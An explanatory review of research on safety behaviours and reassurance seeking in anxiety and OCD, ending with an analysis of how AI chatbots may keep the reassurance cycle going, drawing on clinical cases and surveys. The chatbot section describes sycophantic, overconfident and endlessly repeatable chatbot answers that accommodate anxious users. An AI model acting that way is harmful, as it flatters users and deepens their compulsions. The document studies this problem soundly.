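On average, adding an aid made almost no difference. But individual results ranged from −1.10 to 0.71, a wider spread than chance would explain, so aids probably helped in some cases and did harm in others. Removing safety behaviours had a clearer benefit. The effect size was 0.44, which means the average person told to drop them did better than about two-thirds of those who weren't told to. That estimate comes from only five studies, and the true effect could be small or fairly large.

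A likely reason that adding precautions does nothing, while removing them helps, is that the two sets of studies involved different precautions. In 27 of the 30 comparisons, the experimenters chose the precautions, which may have meant little to the participants, whereas the removal studies targeted people's own habits. Ruth's checking is her own habit, so the removal studies are the better guide to her case.

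Aids looked more helpful when one group still had them during the test, and the same bias could affect research on AI assistants. A study that measured Ruth's anxiety while she could still consult the assistant would probably overstate how much the assistant helps her.

The differences within the table are less secure. Aids did more harm when people could choose whether to use them, but this rests on five comparisons and the difference was not statistically significant. If the effect is real, it would be worrying for an assistant that is always available. The reviews also conflict over which fears are most affected. Lancaster found that aids did harm in specific phobias, while Blakey and Abramowitz thought most of the support for judicious use came from those phobias.

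### What might decide whether an aid does harm

Researchers have proposed several distinctions to explain the mixed results, including one between preventive aids, which shield people during contact with what they fear, and restorative aids, which people use afterwards to feel safe again. Goetz and Lee (2015) had 67 volunteers touch a contaminated object 15 times. One group held a tissue between their skin and the object, another used hand sanitiser after each touch, and a third did neither. The sanitiser group, who had touched the object with bare hands before cleaning them, later completed more steps of a behavioural test than either of the others.

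A later review by Goetz and colleagues also found preventive behaviours more harmful than restorative ones. However, the 2015 experiment had no follow-up and didn't select people for their fear, and nearly all the research on restorative aids concerns problems such as OCD and health anxiety. The distinction between preventive and restorative behaviours is also hard to apply in the clinic, because washing after contact can be the very compulsion that ERP asks a patient with OCD to resist. By analogy, asking the assistant about an email after sending it should do Ruth less harm than asking beforehand, since she has already relied on her own judgement. But if she then asks five times whether it was rude, she may only have postponed her checking.

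Safety aids also differ in whether they let people test the prediction they fear. In work they presented in 2010, Telch and Plasencia examined this with 99 people who feared spiders, using a clear plastic box on the end of a broomstick. In one group, the box trapped the spider. In another, it stood between the spider and the participant, so the spider could move in every direction except straight ahead. A third group had exposure without a box, and a fourth had no exposure. Each exposure group had six three-minute trials.

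People who faced a spider trapped in a box were afterwards no less afraid than people who had no exposure. People who faced a moving spider from behind a box improved about as much as those who faced it without a box. Both setups used a box, so merely having a safety aid doesn't explain the difference. Telch and Lancaster conclude that an aid does harm when it blocks the evidence that would disprove the threat.

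Blakey and Abramowitz point out a weakness in the design, which assumes that people's fears depend on how the spider moves. Some people fear that anxiety will drive them mad, and they could test that fear with a trapped spider. Others fear that the spider will come towards them, which the second box prevented. The sessions were also short, and the participants were students with a fear of spiders rather than patients.

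The principle still helps to separate kinds of help with an email. Suppose Ruth predicts that her plain style will make the supplier complain to her manager. If the assistant corrects only a spelling mistake, the supplier's reply still tests her prediction. If it softens every sentence, the supplier never sees her plain style. Approving the tone falls between the two, because the email stays the same but Ruth's expectations may change.

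The distinction between temporary and permanent use is central to Rachman's proposal but has had the least testing. Lancaster found 26 studies in which researchers added safety behaviours, but only two of them then faded the behaviours out. Most trials compared having an aid throughout with never having one, so they provide little evidence about help that a therapist offers at the start and then withdraws. Blakey and Abramowitz suggest a better test, which would compare patients who go without safety behaviours from the beginning with patients who use them freely in the first third of treatment, sparingly in the second and not at all in the last.

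### Fading

Clinicians use "fading" to mean withdrawing a precaution over the course of treatment. Telch and Lancaster list eight studies in which some patients faded their safety behaviours during exposure while others kept using them. Fading produced better results in all eight. Six of the studies concerned social anxiety, the closest of the problems studied to Ruth's. Lancaster notes that two pairs of reports used the same participants, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than eight independent studies would provide. In some of the studies, participants simply tried to stop using their precautions during a short speech or conversation. The studies support giving up safety behaviours, but they don't show how quickly to do it.

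Telch and Lancaster draw on clinical experience to set the pace at which patients give up safety behaviours. They ask patients to write each behaviour on a card and sort the cards from easiest to hardest to give up. The patient and therapist choose a starting point together, usually taking visible behaviours before mental ones. The therapist warns that anxiety may rise at first, and the patient practises going without the behaviour in the session before trying it at home. Practising together lets the therapist notice if the patient has replaced one safety behaviour with another.

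Ruth's easiest card might be "asking a second time", followed by "asking about routine replies" and then "asking about disputed invoices". If she stopped using the assistant but started forwarding every draft to her husband, she would only be swapping one source of reassurance for another.

Some therapists go further and have patients do the opposite of their usual precaution. Wolitzky and Telch (2009) tested this with 88 people who feared heights, and it worked better than ordinary exposure both immediately and four weeks later. Ruth might do the equivalent by sending a routine email that is slightly blunter than she would like.

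### Coping that looks like a safety behaviour

Therapists teach anxious people coping strategies, which can look identical to safety behaviours. Thwaites and Freeston (2005), in *Safety-Seeking Behaviours: Fact or Function?*, argued that the difference lies in the person's intention, the function they believe the behaviour serves, and the context. A woman may breathe slowly to steady her voice before an interview, while a man with panic disorder may do it in a supermarket because he thinks his heart will otherwise fail.

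Self-talk can differ in the same way. Blakey and Abramowitz describe a man with a fear of germs who tells himself to "relax" on a crowded flight. They class this as a safety behaviour because he is trying to get rid of his anxiety about contamination. Telling himself "it's okay if I get germs on me" would be coping, since he accepts that what he fears might happen. They also imagine a woman who believes that spiders will jump on her head and lay eggs in her hair. If she wears gloves only because she dislikes the texture of a tarantula, the gloves don't protect her from what she fears, so she can still find out whether it happens.

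An experiment by Powers and colleagues (2008) supports the idea that perceived function matters. They gave claustrophobic students the same inactive vitamin C tablet before exposure, but told one group it was a sedative, another a stimulant and a third a placebo. A week later, fear had returned only among those who thought they had taken a sedative. The researchers linked this to lower confidence in their ability to cope.

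The distinction also appears in the treatment of children. Hedtke, Kendall and Tiwari (2009) studied videotaped exposure sessions from a group of 87 anxious young people. Those who did more safety-seeking, such as repeatedly asking for verbal reassurance, improved less, but coping was not linked to worse results. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* calls the link with safety-seeking medium-sized and notes that the study had no follow-up. The children who were hardest to treat may also have asked for the most reassurance, so the study can't show that asking held them back.

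An observer can easily misjudge whether an action is a safety behaviour. Lancaster gives the example of looking away from a spider, which may comfort one person by distracting them from it. But someone who normally watches the spider's every movement to stay safe is giving up a precaution when they look away.

### When the danger is real

Some precautions are justified, such as wearing a seat belt. Blakey and Abramowitz add the example of washing your hands after handling raw meat, which no sensible therapist would ask an anxious patient to stop doing.

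Many situations combine a real risk with an exaggerated one. Blakey and Abramowitz describe people with post-traumatic stress disorder after a car accident, who often keep away from other cars and drive far below the speed limit. Any driver should leave a safe distance, but driving that slowly on an open road is excessive and can be dangerous. A therapist would want such a patient to keep leaving a safe distance but stop driving so slowly.

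The same applies to Ruth's job. Suppose her firm plans to withhold £60,000 from a subcontractor and asks her to draft the formal notice. A badly worded sentence could cost the firm money, so she should have a solicitor check the notice, however anxious or calm she feels. But if the solicitor approves it and Ruth spends the evening asking an AI assistant whether the solicitor might have missed something, those questions may serve the same purpose as her email checks.

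## What happens when other people supply the reassurance?

A person can wear gloves or check a pulse alone, but reassurance has to come from someone else. Kobori and Salkovskis (2013) regarded excessive reassurance seeking as a particularly powerful safety behaviour, complicated by its need for two people. Research on people who seek reassurance and those who give it is the closest human evidence for what an AI assistant's answers might do to an anxious user.

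### Asking for safety rather than information

*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) defines reassurance seeking as turning to someone who may know something about a threat in order to feel more certain of being safe. Unlike someone who asks when the chemist closes and only needs to hear the time, a person seeking reassurance may already have the facts and still need to ask.

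Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. When one woman with OCD was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would call someone in by pretending that a tap was behaving strangely. Once they had looked at it she could walk away, because they had seen the taps last and any harm would not be her fault. She could see the taps herself, so she wanted the other person to share the responsibility. Seven of the ten people with OCD described this motive, compared with two of the ten with health anxiety. If Ruth's husband approves an email, he likewise shares the blame for any trouble it causes.

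All the participants with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. In both groups the doubts soon came back. One woman would leave the doctor's office relieved, think at once of something she should have asked, and decide she needed another appointment. Participants with OCD tended to watch the other person's face for signs of dishonesty or inattention, and a hurried "yes, it's fine" did not satisfy them. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020), a questionnaire study of 53 patients with OCD, found that those with more severe symptoms paid closer attention when seeking reassurance.

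These accounts support the first of the three claims about Ruth, that the help brings relief, at least for people with OCD. They can't establish that reassurance kept anyone's fear going, because the researchers interviewed only people who already sought it excessively, with no comparison group.

### How much families accommodate

Most families of people with OCD provide this kind of help. *Pooled frequency meta-analysis of family-accommodation (FA) in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)* (Pellegrini, Tardivo and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 studies covering 2,750 patients and 3,666 caregivers. About 93% of caregivers accommodated the symptoms at least weekly, and 48% did so daily. Reassurance was the most common form, given weekly by 65% and daily by 30%, followed by waiting for the person to finish a compulsion.

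Parents seem to give more reassurance than the relatives of adults do. Dolan (2026), in *How family accommodation impacts anxiety and OCD treatment across the lifespan*, describes a study by Jacqueline Sperling and colleagues of 67 young people and 131 adults in intensive treatment for anxiety or OCD. Sixty per cent of the parents reported giving reassurance every day, compared with 24% of the adults' relatives. The two groups attended different programmes and filled in partly different questionnaires, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

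Accommodation is also greater when symptoms are worse. *Family accommodation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Hermida-Barros et al., 2024) pooled 108 studies of 8,928 people and found a correlation of 0.42 with the severity of OCD, which means the two measures share about 18% of their variation (0.42 squared). The correlation could arise because accommodation makes OCD worse, or because families do more for a relative who is suffering more. Relatives' own obsessive traits could also contribute by making them quicker to join in.

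Pellegrini and colleagues favour the view that accommodation is mainly a by-product of the illness. They point out that patients whose families accommodate more at the start of treatment improve about as much as other patients. Accommodation also falls when therapists treat only the patient. In the meta-analysis by Hermida-Barros's team, it fell by 2.00 standard deviations with individual cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on anxious thoughts and behaviour, and by 1.17 with family-focused CBT. If families were causing much of the problem, one might expect family-focused CBT to reduce accommodation more.

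This argument is weaker than it looks. The figures for individual and family treatment come from different studies with different patients, so they can't show which treatment reduces accommodation more. How much a family accommodates at the start also can't show what would happen if they kept accommodating throughout treatment. In Sperling's study, for example, clinicians taught all the families to cut back, which may be why those who had accommodated most at the start did no worse. Pellegrini's team also found no link between the frequency of accommodation and the severity of OCD, but their measure counted a caregiver who answered one worried question a day the same as one whose whole day was taken up by rituals.

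Following families over time gives a better idea of whether accommodation leads to anxiety or the reverse. *Testing reciprocal associations between child anxiety and parenting across early interventions* (Novick, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Bertelsen, Himle and Håland that tracked anxious young people through ten sessions of CBT. Among the 73 participants, more accommodation at one session predicted slightly more anxiety at the next (coefficient 0.11), and more anxiety predicted more accommodation later (coefficient 0.23).

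Novick's team criticise the standard version of this method because it mixes differences between families with changes inside a family, so they used models that separate the two in a study of 151 preschool children who were unusually wary of new people and situations. Researchers had randomly assigned the families to a programme for parents alone or one with groups for both parents and children. In the joint programme, changes in parents' accommodation predicted later changes in children's anxiety, and vice versa. Neither pattern appeared in the parent-only programme. Parents rated both anxiety and accommodation, so a parent's mood could have affected both ratings.

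The most likely interpretation is that each person influences the other, and that the anxious person has the stronger influence. Ruth's distress would lead her husband to read the email, and his reading it would make her a little more likely to ask again the next evening.

### Treating a child through the parents

A more direct test is to change what the helper does without treating the anxious person. SPACE, short for Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, comes close, because the therapist sees only the parents. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a protocol for a Dutch study, describes the treatment's 12 weekly sessions. Parents first learn to respond supportively, by acknowledging the child's fear and expressing confidence that the child can cope. They then choose one accommodation to reduce, make a detailed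 plan and tell the child about it in a letter. Once they have reduced that accommodation, they choose another. A father who answers six calls a day from a worried daughter at school might begin by answering only two.

Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, compared SPACE with CBT in 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. They randomly assigned 64 to SPACE, in which the children never met the therapist, and 60 to CBT, in which the parents had no treatment. Ninety-seven children completed all the sessions and assessments, and drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

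This noninferiority trial tested whether SPACE was worse than CBT, the established treatment, by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand. It wasn't, based on ratings by children, by parents and by independent evaluators who didn't know which treatment a child had received. According to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*, about 60% of children in each group no longer had an anxiety disorder afterwards. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

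Later studies have found similar improvements without repeating that comparison. Storch, Guzick and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial comparing standard versus light intensity parent training for anxious youth*, assigned 68 young people with anxiety or OCD to the standard programme or a less intensive version, and about 70% of each group responded. *Tele-SPACE* reports that children's anxiety and mothers' accommodation both fell when 50 mothers took the programme in online groups, but it had no control group. Ghodrat, Aghebati and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)*, randomly assigned parents in Iran to SPACE or another parenting programme. None of the three studies included families who received no treatment.

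### Did less accommodation make the children better?

The trial by Lebowitz's team shows that anxious children can improve as much when a therapist works only with their parents as when they have CBT themselves. This is evidence against the idea that a parent's behaviour merely reflects the child's anxiety, but it doesn't show that reassurance had been maintaining the anxiety or that withdrawing it produced the improvement.

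Some of the children might have improved without any treatment. The trial had no untreated group, so the case that SPACE works relies on earlier evidence that CBT does. SPACE also has parents reduce their accommodation while responding more warmly and with more confidence in the child. Either change, or both, could have produced the improvement, and a trial would need to separate them to find out.

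SPACE reduced accommodation more than CBT did, but the two treatments had similar effects on anxiety. This may mean that reducing accommodation was not the main cause of the improvement, or CBT may have made up the difference in other ways, for example by having children practise facing their fears.

A second analysis of the trial adds to the doubt. In *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021) tested whether any of 39 characteristics predicted which treatment would suit a child better. Accommodation, which both parents and children rated, did not emerge as a predictor, although the most accommodated children might be expected to gain most from SPACE. On the parents' ratings, CBT worked better for children whose parents were less negative towards them during a puzzle task, while SPACE worked better where parents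 were more negative and the child had a higher level of the hormone oxytocin. On the children's own ratings, the most anxious did better with CBT. With so many characteristics and only 124 children, these results need repeating, and the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of accommodation.

Studies that add relatives to a patient's therapy also conflict. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy* notes that involving parents in CBT for anxious children has not improved its short-term results. Pellegrini's team cite a similar finding for childhood OCD from McGrath and Abbott's review of 37 studies. But they also cite Stewart and colleagues' review of treatment for adults with OCD, in which family-based therapies reduced symptoms more than individual ones. Involving relatives may help less when the treatment already teaches the patient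 to stop asking for reassurance, because the family has fewer questions to answer once the patient stops.

We also don't know how far findings about children apply to Ruth. A ten-year-old can't easily get round a parent's decision, because parents control lifts, bedtimes and notes to school. If Ruth's husband stopped reading her emails, she could ask a colleague or an AI assistant to read them instead.

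### Why sudden refusal goes badly

Therapists often tell patients with OCD to stop seeking reassurance, and they ask relatives to withhold it. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare this to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. All 20 people they interviewed said they became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance. Those with OCD also described anger and frustration, and one felt "completely abandoned". Most said they would keep asking until they got an answer, or look for someone else to give one.

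This reaction makes sense if reassurance is a safety behaviour, because the person still believes that something terrible may happen and has just lost their protection. In *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2023), the same researchers argue that telling families to stop does nothing by itself to weaken that belief. It also implies that the family is to blame and offers nothing to replace the reassurance.

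Many carers keep giving reassurance even though they know it helps only briefly, because it calms them too, makes an aggressive outburst less likely and may be the only way to get everyone out of the house. Halldorsson and Salkovskis therefore think it inappropriate for professionals to tell carers simply to withhold reassurance from someone who isn't in treatment.

Therapists can also find it hard to refuse reassurance. In a survey from the same work, 20 international experts reported less difficulty withholding it than 177 therapists did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how advisable they thought it was to give reassurance. The differences that did emerge were small.

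Withdrawing reassurance may still work as a treatment. Exposure is also frightening, and people can benefit from it despite the distress. But patients and families have to be willing to continue treatment.

### Support that leaves the question open

Halldorsson and Salkovskis propose replacing reassurance with emotional support, which they define as encouragement, confidence or assistance to cope with feelings of distress. The helper acknowledges the distress without saying whether the fear is justified. Suppose Ruth asks her husband whether an email sounds rude. "No, it's fine" would be reassurance, and "I'm not answering that" would be refusal. He might offer support by saying, "I can see this is worrying you, and it's hard not knowing how they'll take it. Do you want me to sit with you while you send it?" Adding "they won't mind" would turn this into reassurance.

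The distinction between support and reassurance may be hard to apply. Seven of the ten interviewees with health anxiety couldn't think of a time when they had sought support for it, even after the interviewer defined the term and gave examples. Five of the seven couldn't distinguish support from reassurance. People with OCD recognised the difference more easily, and tended to seek support when they felt low or hopeless rather than anxious. So someone panicking about an email may not want support when a helper offers it.

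*How Do I Say This?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019) compared supportive feedback with the usual kind of refusal, using a kitchen task designed to seem threatening. Participants did the task while a partner watched, then sought reassurance as they decided whether everything was safe. Fifty-one received support and another 51 received the refusal. Those who received support rated their partner's feedback as much more helpful, by 1.22 standard deviations. They also sought less reassurance, by 0.33 standard deviations, but this difference was only a trend. In *What do you really need?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019), 179 participants and their partners read descriptions of both approaches and generally preferred support. That preference matters for whether families will try support, but it doesn't show that support works.

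Causier and Salkovskis asked 36 people with OCD to imagine two scenarios based on their own concerns, one in which they sought and received reassurance and one in which they sought and received emotional support. Participants expected a weaker urge to seek reassurance after imagining support than after imagining reassurance, whichever they imagined first. They also rated support as more helpful for managing their emotions, and said it made them feel calmer, closer to the other person and more as though they were fighting OCD together.

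This is encouraging because it suggests that people with OCD may not experience support as a poor substitute for the answer they wanted. But the participants imagined the conversations, and the main measure was the urge they expected to feel. In a real argument, they might still demand an answer. The study also did not test whether support helped anyone learn that a feared outcome was unlikely or bearable.

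A planned study at University College London will test treatments in a more realistic setting. The Health Research Authority's *A comparison of treatments for reassurance-seeking* describes a case series of 12 NHS patients who have OCD and seek reassurance excessively, each taking part with one loved one. During their ordinary therapy, patients will spend four weeks alternating between response prevention alone, in which they resist seeking reassurance, and response prevention with emotional support. They will rate daily how well each approach works, and patients and loved ones will later rate how acceptable each approach was. An ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in October 2025, and no results are available yet.

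The design should show whether support makes it easier to go without reassurance. It is less suited to showing lasting effects, because each approach is used for only a week at a time and what a patient learns in a supported week may carry over into the next. Both approaches also withhold reassurance, so the study can't show what would have happened if the loved ones had kept giving it.

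## What changes when the reassurance comes from a chatbot?

If Ruth asks her husband about the same email four times, he will probably tell her to send it, but a chatbot will answer her fifth question as readily as her first. In 2026 two groups of clinicians argued that differences like this make chatbots especially likely to keep anxiety going. Both arguments extend the research on safety behaviours to chatbots, and both are still theories. The relevant observations come mostly from single patients, online posts and surveys.

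### Relief on demand

In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude and Ashley Golden describe a model they call "transdiagnostic", meaning that it covers several disorders, in this case OCD and the anxiety disorders. Aboujaoude explained it to Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, an episode of the podcast *CrisisTalk*. Someone with a doubt asks a chatbot about it and feels better immediately, but the relief doesn't last. When the doubt returns, only another equally fast answer will calm them. By continuing to ask, they avoid the experience they most need, which is to feel the anxiety and wait for it to fade without help.

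Aboujaoude thinks several features of chatbots strengthen this cycle. Chatbots tend to agree with the user, are available around the clock, and sound as if they could never be wrong. They also lack what he calls social friction. If a man with OCD asks his partner three or four times whether the stove is off, the partner will eventually stop answering, and the man will start to feel embarrassed. With a chatbot, no such awkwardness ends the conversation.

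The model covers perfectionism as well as doubt. One of Aboujaoude's patients used to spend three or four hours planning each business trip because he had to find the best route, departure time, connection and price. After he discovered chatbots, the planning took 10 to 12 hours. A travel agent or colleague would have lost patience, but the chatbot kept helping him look for a better itinerary. He already had the habit, so the example suggests that a chatbot can make an existing problem worse.

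Aboujaoude also believes that chatbots are causing anxiety in people who never had it before, and his group has begun to study this. His belief is a clinician's impression, and psychiatrists can't judge from their clinics how often chatbot use goes wrong because they mostly see people whose difficulties have become serious. His estimate that more than 70% of the general population seeks emotional support from chatbots is also far above the 10% Pew found in its survey of US adults.

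### Therapeutic friction

Zaboski and colleagues use a more exact term, "therapeutic friction", for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person's surroundings leave in place long enough for learning to happen. It differs from response prevention, which is something the patient does, and from tolerance of uncertainty, which is an ability the patient has. Ruth might resolve not to ask anyone about an email and be capable of waiting for the supplier's reply. But if an assistant built into her email program tells her that her tone is fine before she can press send, it removes the uncertainty before she can learn from it.

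They list five properties of a source of answers that affect how much friction remains: how fast it answers, how completely the answer settles the doubt, how closely the answer fits the particular fear, what the person must give up to get it, and how many times the person can ask before the source declines. They mainly compare chatbots with relatives. The table adds search engines and applies all five properties to Ruth's case.

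| Property | A relative | A search engine | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Answers when awake, nearby and free | Seconds, plus the time to read | Seconds, at any hour |
| Certainty | Limited by what they know, and they may hesitate | Pages may disagree with each other | Usually fluent and confident, though some models hedge |
| Fit | Close, but Ruth has to accept the wording she gets | Covers worries like hers, but not her own email | Covers her exact email, and she can rephrase until the answer fits |
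| Cost | Embarrassment, and the risk of annoying someone | Some effort, but no embarrassment | Almost none |
| Repeatability | A few times before they refuse | No limit, but often the same pages | No limit, with a fresh answer each time |

A chatbot may differ from a search engine mainly in how closely its answers fit the user's situation. One poster in Barkhuff's sample could get reassurance from Google too, but found that it never went into specifics the way ChatGPT did. Searching can also frighten people. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) cites earlier research which found that health searches may lead from common symptoms to serious diseases. But the two tools are becoming harder to tell apart, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. Another of Barkhuff's posters said that one of these answers drew them into a new obsession, and that they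 then asked for reassurance about it.

Of the five properties, cost has the clearest experimental support, since Wong and Pittig found that people avoided less when avoiding meant giving up a reward. Nobody has run comparable experiments on how closely an answer fits a person's fear or how often they can get one.

The list may also leave out shared responsibility, which matters to people with OCD. The woman who called someone in to look at her bathroom taps wanted a witness who would share the blame if anything went wrong. A husband can look at the taps, but a chatbot has only what she types. For someone with her motive, a chatbot's answer could be worse than a relative's in the way that matters most to her, however quick and easy it is to get.

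Zaboski's team add that friction is not good in itself, since an environment that never answers anything would be a poor place to recover. People can also cause the same problem as machines. A husband who answered Ruth instantly, with complete certainty and as often as she liked would remove friction in the same way. The team's claim is therefore about this kind of answer, and how well it applies to a particular chatbot depends on how that product behaves at the time. Companies update their models without notice, so two patients using the same product in the same month may have had different conversations.

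### Three ways to lose friction

Zaboski and colleagues propose three routes by which a chatbot could remove friction. The first is that its reassurance may act as a supernormal stimulus, the biologists' term for an exaggerated version of a natural trigger. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at their parent's beak for food, but they peck harder at an oversized painted one. A chatbot may similarly exaggerate human reassurance, because it seldom hesitates and the user can ask for new versions until one matches the doubt exactly.

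This comparison holds only if anxious people find a chatbot's reassurance more compelling than a person's, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 24 adults who reported having OCD. Many found human contact uniquely reassuring. One described how much it helped during a flare-up to hear from an expert who had treated others with OCD. Several worried that AI would make mistakes. But the interviews, held in 2024, were about health care technology in general and included only one planned question about AI, so they record opinions more than experience of asking a chatbot for reassurance.

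The second route is sycophancy. Suppose someone asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A therapist would want them to discover that touching door handles does them no harm. A chatbot that accepts the user's view of the danger might instead list remote possibilities in an even-handed tone and then reassure them. The user would feel comforted but also more convinced that the question had been worth asking.

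A chatbot should hedge more if the problem is that it gives too much certainty, but hedging could make things worse if the problem is that it takes the fear too seriously. For example, "Your email is probably fine, although some readers might find it a little abrupt" gives Ruth less certainty than "it's polite", but it also gives her a new reason to worry.

The third route is accommodation. A relative who answers the same question every night may notice what is happening, refuse to answer, or agree to join the treatment, as parents do in SPACE. A chatbot doesn't reliably recognise the pattern, and it can't join the treatment. So a patient who asks a chatbot instead of a relative loses someone who might have stopped the reassurance.

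Zaboski's team expect this to matter most in OCD. They also expect it to matter in body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, because users can upload photographs and ask about them indefinitely. Someone who hoards could ask a chatbot for more things to check before throwing anything away. The theory should apply least to compulsive hair-pulling and skin-picking, where relief comes mainly from the physical act.

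No study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. The argument that it does is based on the similarity between a chatbot's answers and a family's accommodation. Research on families has not settled cause and effect, so the same uncertainty applies to chatbots.

### What people with OCD post about AI

Of the Reddit posts in Barkhuff's study, 31 were about compulsions, 35 described obsessions about AI, and 38 discussed AI and OCD in other ways, with some posts in more than one group. Sixteen of the 35 posts about obsessions described existential fears, such as AI destroying the world, and others concerned false accusations of using AI to cheat. People with these obsessions were afraid of AI and were not necessarily getting help from it, so only the 31 posts about compulsions bear directly on reassurance.

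Some of those posts support the idea that chatbots remove social friction. One poster had started going to ChatGPT for reassurance instead of to friends, and suspected that the friends took the lack of questions as a sign of improvement. If this happens often, relatives and therapists could mistake the switch to a chatbot for recovery, because they would hear fewer worried questions even if the person was asking as many as ever.

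Other posts suggest problems that are less likely when the reassurance comes from a relative. One person found confessing to ChatGPT a great help, then panicked on realising that the conversations were not private and that they could no longer delete them. Another had felt more anxious since starting to use ChatGPT for reassurance and asked the forum whether it might be the cause. That is a reasonable suspicion, but people often seek more reassurance when their OCD is getting worse for other reasons.

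One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions altogether, while another had found that AI encouraged their compulsions. These reports don't show how models respond in controlled tests, but they do show that people who use AI for reassurance can have very different experiences. The sample may also overrepresent people who had trouble, because many posts on the forum warned others against seeking reassurance from AI, and people who had no trouble with it had less reason to write.

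### Hailey, whose case resembles Ruth's

The fullest clinical account, Armstrong's (2026) *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well controlled. She had finished university without AI and had been proud of her essays. In the summer of 2024 her boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT to give customer emails a consistent, professional tone. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her work emails and told her therapist, without being asked, that she was worried about becoming dependent on it.

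Her method was much like Ruth's. She would ask ChatGPT whether a message read as aggressive, change it, and ask "How about now?" She uploaded text conversations with a new partner to find out whether he was losing interest. She asked it to predict how her graduate school applications would go and whether she and a former boyfriend would get back together. She used it several times a day when life was uncertain, but could go days without it when life was calmer. She never used it to choose presents or plan a birthday, because she trusted her own judgement there.

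Hailey's use of ChatGPT rose and fell with her uncertainty, which is good evidence about the function it served. If she had simply found it convenient, her use would have followed her workload. She did use it to save time when summarising long texts, but even then she came to feel less able to read them unaided.

Hailey also knew about sycophancy and tried to guard against it. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" Sometimes an answer began with a warning that it would be hard to read, which made it more believable to her. She still asked ChatGPT to confirm that it wasn't trying to please her, so her attempt to avoid false reassurance gave her something else to seek reassurance about.

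Hailey found it hard to stop asking about her graduate school applications, even though asking made her more distressed. This fits Lovibond's expectation model better than simple negative reinforcement, in which relief drives the habit, although an occasional comforting answer could also have kept her asking.

Over time Hailey became less sure of her abilities. She would stare at the screen when she had something to write. When her therapist asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence. This is close to what the theory predicts, but it is one patient's recollection. Armstrong used no standard measures, had no way to separate a real decline from an imagined one, and does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. Hailey had doubted her judgement and sought reassurance from other people long before she used ChatGPT, and her break-up and graduate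 applications would have unsettled many people.

### Ashton, who got sensible answers

Armstrong doesn't assess the quality of ChatGPT's answers to Hailey. A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use, which JMIR published for clinicians to discuss, describes an AI whose answers were medically reasonable. The patient, "Ashton", is 17 and has OCD centred on skin cancer, for which his father was treated when Ashton was about ten. By 15, Ashton was examining his skin for roughly three hours a day and asking his parents for reassurance several times a day. He improved steadily during a year of ERP, which his parents helped him practise at home.

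Then, over two months, he became more distressed by his intrusive thoughts and less able to tolerate uncertainty, and he began asking his parents for reassurance again. He eventually told his psychologist that throughout this time he had been secretly uploading photographs of marks on his skin and asking an AI whether they looked cancerous. It consistently indicated that they were not obviously concerning. Each answer brought brief relief, and then a new mark would start the process again.

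Nothing in the case suggests flattery or emotional attachment. Ashton compared the AI to a Google search, and when the psychologist asked if he thought of it as a friend, he said he "wasn't stupid". If the relapse came from his questions, better medical advice would not have prevented it, because the answers he got were already sound. ERP had taught him to leave a mark unexamined, and every photograph undid some of that practice.

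But the timing fits the opposite explanation equally well. His OCD may have flared up first, for some unrelated reason, and led him to seek reassurance from both the AI and his parents. It is unclear from the published case whether Ashton is a real patient or a composite written for teaching. The case describes the problem clearly but is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

### Three years of panic attacks

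Pan, who has panic disorder, examined his own use of ChatGPT over three years. His two co-authors advised on the study but did not examine his private records. From chat logs, health records and diaries, he reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of them. He then classified its replies, and 636 had one clear main purpose:

| Main purpose of the reply | Replies |
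|---|---|
| Explaining a symptom | 207 |
| Checking whether he needed outside help | 155 |
| Reassuring him | 114 |
| Interrupting his repeated checking | 97 |
| Suggesting something to do | 63 |

Reassurance was a minority of what he received, and ChatGPT tried to interrupt his checking almost as often as it reassured him. He once entered a blood pressure reading and asked whether it was safe. ChatGPT told him that a single reading didn't establish an emergency. He measured again and reported the new number, and later wrote that his blood pressure was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT then pointed out that he was waiting for a good number before letting himself feel safe, and asked him to stop. He admitted to taking more than 30 readings in half an hour.

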